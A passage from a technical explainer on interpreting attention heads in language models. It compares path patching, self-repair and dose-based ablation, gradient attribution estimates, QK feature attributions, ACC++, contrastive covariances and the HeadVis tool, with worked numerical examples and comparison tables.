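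Testing only the obvious combinations of heads can easily miss something, as another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, then compared the two logit differences, which should have stayed close if the circuit was complete. The differences did stay close for randomly chosen sets and for whole groups such as the Name Movers. But when the researchers built up sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's normal logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no clear interpretation.

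A large joint effect shows that the receiver depends on something in the set, but some heads in the set may contribute nothing. Replacing more heads together may also move the model further from any state that a real text would produce. Patching random sets of the same size, as Gandikota and colleagues did in Qwen3-VL-8B, helps to rule out general disruption as the cause.

### Freezing the heads that were not patched

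An experimenter can see the effect on the answer without this interference by holding the other heads' attention patterns fixed. Kamath and colleagues tried this with the Aunt Sally prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had found features at "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle, and they removed them from the keys of selected heads. The model then suggested generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

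They had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this result. They suspected that when one head stopped attending to "Sally", a later head began to do so. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not altering, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads.

Freezing only prevented the heads' attention from changing, so they kept any attention they already had on "Sally" and could still help the model repeat the name. Freezing still made the intervention much stronger, which suggests that compensation through attention also occurs in a much larger model than GPT-2 small. But Kamath and colleagues mention the result only in a note, without detailed figures, and offer the explanation as a hypothesis. Recording which heads shift their attention towards "Sally" when they aren't frozen would test it directly.

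### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backup is often a response that was present all along, rather than a reserve that switches on when something fails. On their account, some later components oppose an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, even in a normal run. When an experimenter removes the signal, the opposition disappears too.

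Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later component responds by subtracting 1.8, for a net gain of 1.2. Deleting the head removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by 1.2, which is the head's total effect. No backup component became active, but an experimenter who expected a fall of 3 would wrongly conclude that the later component had repaired 1.8.

One deletion can't distinguish these explanations, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed an early component in steps. They set its activation to

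activation = midpoint + (λ / 2) × (base value − source value)

where the midpoint is the average of its values on the base and source prompts. They call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the component has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which of the two prompts is running, and at −1 it has the source prompt's value. A component that switches on only after a loss should stay flat at first and then rise. A proportional response should follow a straight line:

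contribution = a constant + slope × λ

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units, mostly single neurons. The contributions of 68 units reliably rose or fell as the signal from these neurons changed, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it.

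For one opposing neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted contribution to the right answer was about −2.95 in the normal run, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 at the source value. If a deletion happened to land on the midpoint, this neuron would seem to add 1.16 in response, even though its contribution would still be negative.

The fitted lines predicted the contributions at two further doses with a median error of at most 9 percent of each unit's range. Curved fits predicted them better, so the straight line is only an approximation. Beyond the source value, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

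Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, varying Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten of the heads they examined are in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven fit the linear relationship, and all seven opposed the signal. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by 11.2 at −0.13. Even 10.0, itself a Name Mover, had a slope of −0.05, so it partly makes up for the other two.

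Head 11.10 did not fit at first, because its response fell and then rose. It reads the Name Movers' signal largely through 10.7, another compensating head, which was reacting at the same time and masking 11.10's response. Once Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the Name Movers, 11.10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled.

Their analysis of the weights also points to attention. Later heads whose query weights aligned more closely with the Name Movers' output had steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.82). Alignment with the key or value weights showed no such relationship. This is expected if later heads at END can respond only through their queries, but the correlation is based on only ten heads.

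### How to read a small effect

If the dose account is right, a small change in the answer may accurately measure a head's total effect, and the larger direct effect is misleading. If a backup head is compensating instead, the head matters but has a substitute. In either case, the head's attention could have shifted a great deal, so a small change in the answer doesn't show that the patch failed to redirect it.

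The account does not rule out that some heads are real backups. Heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of the backup heads that behave most like Name Movers, had slopes too close to zero to detect. But Ahmad and colleagues left 10.0 running, whereas Wang and colleagues had disabled all three Name Movers. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 might respond only when all three are disabled. Testing this would require varying all three together in small steps.

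The GPT-2 result is also somewhat fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues left the normal run out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer passed their test, and one head in an earlier layer, which the intervention cannot affect, began to pass. The larger models performed only one task, and the researchers chose units whose output directions pointed to words about truth or falsity. The proportion of opposing units could be quite different for other tasks or units.

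The dose account does explain why different ablations can show different amounts of self-repair. If a component has the value 3 on the base prompt and 1 on the source prompt, the midpoint is 2, so setting the component to 2 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2, well past the source value. The dose from mean ablation also varies between heads. Replacing Name Mover 9.6's activation with its average put it outside the range between the two prompts' values in 40 percent of the pairs, compared with 8 percent for 9.9.

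### What each remedy assumes

The right remedy depends on whether the question is about where a head attends or how it affects the answer.

| Remedy | What it can show | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the receiving head's scores and pattern | Whether the patch redirected that head | The experimenter has picked the right head; the answer may not depend on it |
| Patch several senders together | Causes that no single patch reveals | The set includes every sender that can supply the signal |
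| Freeze the other heads' patterns | The effect on the answer when no other head changes where it attends | MLPs and normalisation can still compensate |
| Disable the backup heads as well | Whether the model needs the receiving head when the known substitutes are gone | The list of substitutes is complete, and they do little else |
| Freeze the normalisation factors | The effect without rescaling | Heads and MLPs can still compensate |
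| Change the activation in steps | Whether later components respond in proportion | The two prompts give the activation clearly different values |

Freezing patterns also distorts the measurement. When a patch makes the Name Movers attend less to "Mary", head 10.7 would normally attend less to "Mary" too. With its pattern frozen, it keeps suppressing a name that the model no longer strongly predicts. Freezing also blocks later heads that would have reinforced the change, so the result is not just the true effect with the interference removed. The experimenter must also leave the receiving head's pattern unfrozen.

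A better use of freezing is to run the same path patch twice, once with the later heads' attention patterns free to change and once with them held at their base values. The receiving head's pattern should be identical in both runs, because the runs differ only after that head. Any difference between the model's answers in the two runs then measures how much later changes in attention hid or added to the effect.

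## What do the tests cost, and can cheaper methods replace them?

Path patching tests one sender head and one receiver head at a time, so the number of tests grows with the number of pairs of heads. The sender must be in an earlier layer than the receiver. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 12 heads in each layer, which makes 66 × 12 × 12 = 9,504 pairs of heads. Each sender can act through the receiver's query or its keys, so there are 19,008 paths to test. A model with 36 layers of 32 heads, the size of the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, has eight times as many heads but 68 times as many paths.

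### Counting the runs

The first two passes of path patching record the source and base prompts, and every later test on those prompts can reuse the recordings. The other two passes apply to a single path. Leaving out the recordings, a full search takes this many runs:

| | GPT-2 small | 36 layers of 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 1,152 |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 645,120 |
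| Query and key paths | 19,008 | 1,290,240 |
| Runs for one pair of prompts | 38,016 | 2,580,480 |
| Runs for 200 pairs of prompts | 7.6 million | 516 million |

At ten runs a second, testing 200 pairs of prompts would take about nine days for GPT-2 small and more than a year and a half for the larger model. Testing the keys at each position separately would take longer, because a 14-token sentence raises the number of key paths in GPT-2 small from 9,504 to 133,056.

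Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, also count two forward passes per edge for this kind of patching, while Chen and colleagues count about one. One pass is enough if the MLPs between sender and receiver stay fixed, because the experimenter can then calculate the altered query from the recordings. This halves the number of passes, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of edges.

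### Searching only where it matters

Wang and colleagues avoided the full search in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the answer and treating each group of heads as a single receiver. The queries of the three Name Movers have 120 possible senders. The four S-Inhibition Heads have 96 for their queries and 96 for their keys, and the two Induction Heads have 72 for each. That makes 456 query and key paths, or 2.4 percent of those in the full search.

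This shortcut can miss heads, because the search finds a head only if it affects something already on the list. When Wang and colleagues found no sender to the queries of the S-Inhibition Heads, that branch of the search ended, whether or not a sender existed. Grouping receivers can also cause the search to miss a sender that affects only one head in the group.

Another shortcut is to patch whole queries and keys first, then trace only the ones that matter. The first step takes one run per head for the queries and one for the keys, or 2,304 runs in the larger model for each pair of prompts. If ten queries turn out to matter, tracing them takes another 11,200 runs, because each head has 560 earlier heads on average and each earlier head takes two runs. The total is 13,504 runs, about 1/190 of the number in the full search.

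A whole-vector patch can miss causes too. If one sender adds 2 to the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" and another subtracts 2, replacing both at once may change nothing. The experimenter would then drop the head before testing either sender. The experimenter would also drop a head whose attention shifts only when both its query and its keys change, unless the first round patches both together.

### Estimating every patch at once

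Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient. The experimenter records the base and source prompts, then uses one backward pass to find how steeply the logit difference responds to each activation. For a query, the estimated effect of a patch is

estimated effect = (source query − base query) · (gradient of the logit difference with respect to the query)

The same recordings give an estimate for every sender if we replace the whole change in the query with that sender's contribution to it. The computation required no longer depends on the number of paths.

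The estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly, but the softmax is nonlinear. If a head chooses between two positions and gives one of them weight w, the slope of w with respect to the log-odds is w(1 − w). This slope is 0.25 when the head attends equally to both positions, and almost zero when nearly all its attention goes to one.

Suppose the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" are 6, which gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9975. A patch that lowers the log-odds by 8, to −2, reduces the weight to 0.12. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02 instead of 0.88. Ranking paths by this estimate would place the patched path among those that hardly matter, even though the patch turns the head away from "Mary". The gradient can also overestimate an effect. Starting from equal attention, it predicts that raising the log-odds by 8 adds 2 to the weight, which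 can never exceed 1.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed a correction for queries and keys as part of a method called AtP*. The correction calculates the head's new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate how they affect the output. If full attention to "Mary" adds 4 to the logit difference and full attention to "John" subtracts 4, the logit difference rises by 8 per unit of weight moved from "John" to "Mary". The corrected estimate for the patch above is 8 × −0.88, or about −7.0, compared with −0.16 from the plain gradient. Recalculating one head's softmax takes far less compute than running the model again. But the rest of the estimate is still linear, so a later head with a saturated softmax can cause the same kind of error.

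Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. In the same example, the average slope at five evenly spaced steps from log-odds of −2 to 6 is 0.097. Multiplying this by the total log-odds change of 8 gives 0.78, much closer to the true change of 0.88. This calculation assumes that the log-odds change evenly as the experimenter blends one prompt's token vectors into the other's, which may not happen in a real model.

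### How well do the estimates work on one prompt?

Wu and Barez tested the version that uses integrated gradients by keeping only high-scoring edges and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they kept 1,000 of 32,491 edges. The kept edges recovered roughly 65 percent of the model's performance when scores were averaged over many sentences, but less than 50 percent on average when scores came from a single sentence.

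The method did worse on harder questions. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, it needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than a random selection. Averaging over more steps didn't help. Wu and Barez attribute the poor results to noise in the gradients, which averaging over many prompts reduces, and to the method scoring each edge as if the others stayed the same.

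The model doesn't seem to need so many edges. Wu and Barez noticed that a paraphrase could lead to a good set of edges when the original question did not, so they sampled several candidate sets and kept the best. For an MMLU question, a set with 1.3 percent of the edges then recovered about 60 percent of the model's performance on average.

Accuracy is also hard to measure on a single question. On one marketing question, the model slightly favoured the wrong options (−0.04), while a set of 5,000 edges favoured the right one (0.10). The set scored 215 percent on a common measure of recovered performance. Wu and Barez replaced that measure with one that penalises any departure from the model's own behaviour, and the same set scored zero.

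All these figures combine queries, keys, values and MLPs, so they don't show how much of the error comes from the softmax. An experimenter who only wants to know where a head attends can avoid that error, because with the keys fixed, the log-odds between two positions are exactly linear in the query. Recorded activations are then enough to calculate how each direct change to the query would affect those log-odds. Several newer methods use this linearity to explain the attention score instead of the model's answer.

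### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which let them write each vector as a sum of features plus a constant bias and an error. Multiplying out the score then gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K vⱼ) / √d + terms that involve a bias or an error

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the query position, and bⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for feature j at the key position. Each product is a QK attribution. Sorting the products by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the score.

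An induction prompt shows that one attention score can have several independent sources. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads that attend to "Sue", query features for "Mary" match key features for the token after "Mary". Separately, query features for the name of an aunt or uncle match similar key features. The cross terms between the two kinds of match are weak. The query's bias also interacts with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names by default.

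The researchers also had to work out which heads to analyze this way. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Placing features at every layer solves this, because each edge in the graph then passes through at most one attention head at a time, and the researchers can calculate each head's share. However, the graph's attributions through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

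### Testing the features by steering

This method recovered much of what the frozen graph of the World War II question had left out. In the heads that attend to option B, "correct answer" features on the key side interact with both the query-side bias and query-side features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the model has to choose an option.

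To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys around option B. In two further tests, they also strengthened those features around option A or option C. They report that these interventions confirmed the mechanism. But they could not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the information that reached that token from the question.

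Their other test case begins with "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the colour is red. Two sets of heads attend from the colour to "banana", concordance heads when the colour fits and discordance heads when it doesn't. A yellow feature in the query combined with a banana feature in the key raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while a red feature does the reverse. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls that bananas are yellow and then compares the two colours.

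In the yellow prompt, the researchers added a red feature to these heads' queries and subtracted a yellow one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate strengths. This is strong evidence about targeting because they changed only the queries and measured both the attention and the answer.

In further tests, scaling up the output of a single concordance or discordance head could flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through a concordance head took more scaling than changing "Yes" to "No" through a discordance head. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to be accepted, but one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

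The same heads respond similarly to "18+5=23?". The query contains features for numbers that are 5 apart. These features raise the concordance heads' scores when the second number is 5 and lower them when it is 6. The researchers report only attention patterns and attributions for this case, so the evidence for the proposed cause is weaker than for the banana prompt.

A third steering test used a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), which the model completes with "grand". Suppressing features for "opposite" on the query side made the model offer words closer in meaning to "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing features for "adjective" on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

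### What a list of products leaves out

A large product doesn't have to affect where the head looks. Suppose one query signal matches names and adds 5 to the scores of both "Mary" and "John", and another subtracts 2 from the score of "John". "Mary" then scores 5 and "John" scores 3. The list for "Mary" contains only the first signal, which can't explain why the head attends more to "Mary" because it raises both scores equally. The second signal explains the difference, but it appears only in the list for "John", as a negative term.

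Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method calculates the products at every position, including the negative ones, but a person must search them for the important competitors. Subtracting one position's list from another's would remove the shared terms, if the researcher knows which competitor to choose.

The features also have to capture what the head reads. If much of a score comes from error terms, the list explains only the rest. Steering is limited because the experimenter chooses which feature to change and how strongly. The banana test shows that a red feature can redirect these heads, but the strength needed may differ from what the word "red" supplies in an ordinary run. Patching in the query from the red prompt would use the strength that occurs in that run.

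### Finding signals without trained features

Franco and Crovella avoided trained features by splitting each head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, and their traces needed only one run per sentence. The number of directions a head uses reflects what it does. Head 4.11, which attends to the preceding token, relies mainly on one direction, and head 8.6 consistently uses about six. Head 3.0, which attends to identical tokens, uses many, as expected if it has to compare whole names.

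After Franco and Crovella filtered the trace down to its most frequent edges, 52 percent of its heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, and the trace contained 69 percent of that circuit. The additional heads are not necessarily errors. For example, head 2.8 attends to the verb and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6. Franco and Crovella also tested the signal that one head sends another by removing it and by doubling it, and doubling it usually raised the logit difference. As a control, they used random directions from the same head.

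*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor, ACC++, that deals directly with competition in the softmax. Given a head that attends from one position to another, the method splits the head's input into candidate signals, each being what one earlier component writes along one direction. It then scores every candidate by its effect on the attention weight and removes the highest-scoring ones until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the query side and the key side separately.

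If candidate i adds c(i, j) to the score of position j, its credit for the attention to position s is

credit(i) = average of p(s) × [c(i, s) − Σⱼ p(j) c(i, j)]

where p is the attention pattern. The average runs over 64 steps as all the scores grow from zero to their recorded values. The bracket compares the candidate's contribution at s with its weighted average over all positions, so a signal that adds the same amount everywhere gets no credit. Averaging from zero also avoids the flat part of the softmax, because the head starts from even attention. With two positions and log-odds of 6, a signal that supplies 4 of the 6 gets a credit of 0.33. The slope at the recorded scores alone would give it 0.01.

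Chen and colleagues account for competition more simply. They fix the query and take the standard deviation of a component's contribution to the score across key positions, so a constant contribution again scores zero. They report that knockouts in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters support these scores. Their measure gives a component's overall influence on the pattern, while ACC++ identifies what raised the weight on one chosen position.

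ACC++ produces much smaller traces than the version between it and the 2024 method. On the indirect-object task, the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. When Franco and colleagues removed or boosted the selected signals, performance on the task changed substantially. Changing random signals had much weaker effects.

The traces suggest that Name Mover 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to". When the right answer comes first, as in the Mary and John sentence, Name Mover 9.9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure. Averaging over both orders would blend the two mechanisms. A language model wrote these descriptions of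 the signals. In a test, the descriptions fitted better than chance for only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

The stopping rule also determines what the trace explains. For this task, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of readable tokens, or 0.18 for 14 tokens. With the earlier scores of 5 for "Mary" and 3 for "John", and scores of zero for 12 other words, "Mary" has a weight of 0.82. The search for names gets the most credit because it separates both names from the other 12 words. Removing it lowers the weight on "Mary" to 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the procedure stops. The trace would explain why the head attends to a name but omit the signal that made it attend more to "Mary" than to "John".

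Unlike patching, ACC++ needs no source prompt, so it can include signals that would be present in any sentence of this kind. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so part of the explanation may stop at the MLP.

### Starting from a known feature

A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can look for the directions that carry it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, did this for the category that a prompt requests from a list. They used 2,000 prompts to collect queries, keys of items that match the requested category and keys of items that don't. Their method multiplies each query with each kind of key and takes the difference between the averages:

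difference = average of (query × matching keyᵀ) − average of (query × other keyᵀ)

Each product is a matrix that pairs every entry of the query with every entry of the key. Whatever matching and non-matching keys share cancels out, and what remains shows which query directions go with which key directions.

The method was first tested on single attention heads trained on artificial data with known features. It recovered the correct number of dimensions when the head had room to represent the features separately, but not when the features had to share dimensions.

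In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, each of five categories, such as fruit or vehicles, needed only one dimension. To test these five dimensions, Lee and colleagues swapped only these components between the keys of two items in the same list. Attention moved from the requested item to the other one, much more than when they swapped five random dimensions. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so the head must also use information outside these five dimensions. Sharma and colleagues had redirected such heads by transplanting whole queries from other prompts, and the key swap helps to show which part of the keys those queries match.

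They repeated the analysis on prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and then ask where one of the objects is. The selected heads match both the object's identity and its place in the order. Swapping either feature in the keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The method can also calculate how much of each attention score the two features explain. For one head, this showed that the order signal partly favoured a wrong box, which would be easy to miss in the final attention weights.

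These tests measured attention directly, so compensation by later heads is not a concern. But the method can find only features that the researcher has defined. If the model combines or divides those features differently, the recovered directions may mix several of the model's features or cover only part of one.

### Browsing many texts

Studying a head on a single task can miss other things it does. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) address this separate problem in *HeadVis*. Their interactive tool shows a head's attention over many texts and calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens on request. When they returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers, they found that none of the texts that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head also matched other content that the model had marked as relevant, such as the label in a sentiment task. Their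 best guess is that the head has one general function, but they are not fully convinced.

One of their examples shows why an attribution needs a test. An early head attends from the second part of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. The attributions on individual examples seemed to fit every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had indicated.

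Another head attends to things that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities are in one country when one of them isn't. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". The largest product in the attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key.

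Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Because "a" comes earlier in the text, its key could not change, so the difference must have come from the country's side. The median weight for 51 other African countries was 0.27, so something besides a mismatch with Zambia also matters. Luger and colleagues also found an earlier head that attends from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and writes the Zambian features at "a". A path patch from that head into the later head's key would test whether those features affect the later head's attention.

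The tool examines one pair of tokens at a time. Luger and colleagues note that it would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which a head can implement by giving A a higher score than B.

### From a proposed cause to a tested one

The methods differ in what a researcher must supply and in how their creators checked the results:

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | Causal check |
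|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates (Wu and Barez) | Two prompts and a fixed number of passes | Estimated effect of every patch | Keep only the selected edges |
| QK attributions (Kamath and colleagues) | Trained features at every layer | Pairs of features that add to a score | Steer features in the query or keys |
| Sparse attention decomposition (Franco and Crovella) | One run | Earlier heads and the directions they use | Remove or double signals, with random controls |
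| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | One run and a threshold | Signals whose removal ends the attention | Remove or boost signals, with random controls |
| Contrastive covariances (Lee and colleagues) | A chosen feature and many labelled keys | Directions that carry the feature | Swap those parts of two keys |
| HeadVis (Luger and colleagues) | Trained features, many texts and a person's judgement | Hypotheses about a head's general role | Change the text |

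Gradient estimates, QK attributions and browsing in HeadVis identify possible causes but don't test them. Contrastive covariances likewise give only candidate directions until someone swaps them. ACC++ goes further by recalculating the attention weight after removing each signal. This shows what the removal would do to one head, but measuring the effect on the model's answer requires another run. Steering, swapping and patching test causes, though each result depends on the change the experimenter chose to make.

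Methods that need less compute are therefore most useful for deciding which patches to run. If one of them cuts the possible senders to a typical head's query from 560 to 20, path patching takes 40 runs per pair of prompts instead of 1,120. But the 20 may leave out an important sender, and testing only those 20 can't reveal the omission.

Two further patches can test whether the list of 20 senders is nearly complete. The experimenter patches all 20 together, then patches the whole query, and compares the resulting shifts in attention. If patching the senders lowers the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" by 3.8 and patching the whole query lowers them by 4, the list accounts for nearly all of the difference between the prompts. If patching the senders lowers the log-odds by only 1, the list is missing something important, such as an MLP, the token's own vector or a head that the cheaper method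 overlooked.
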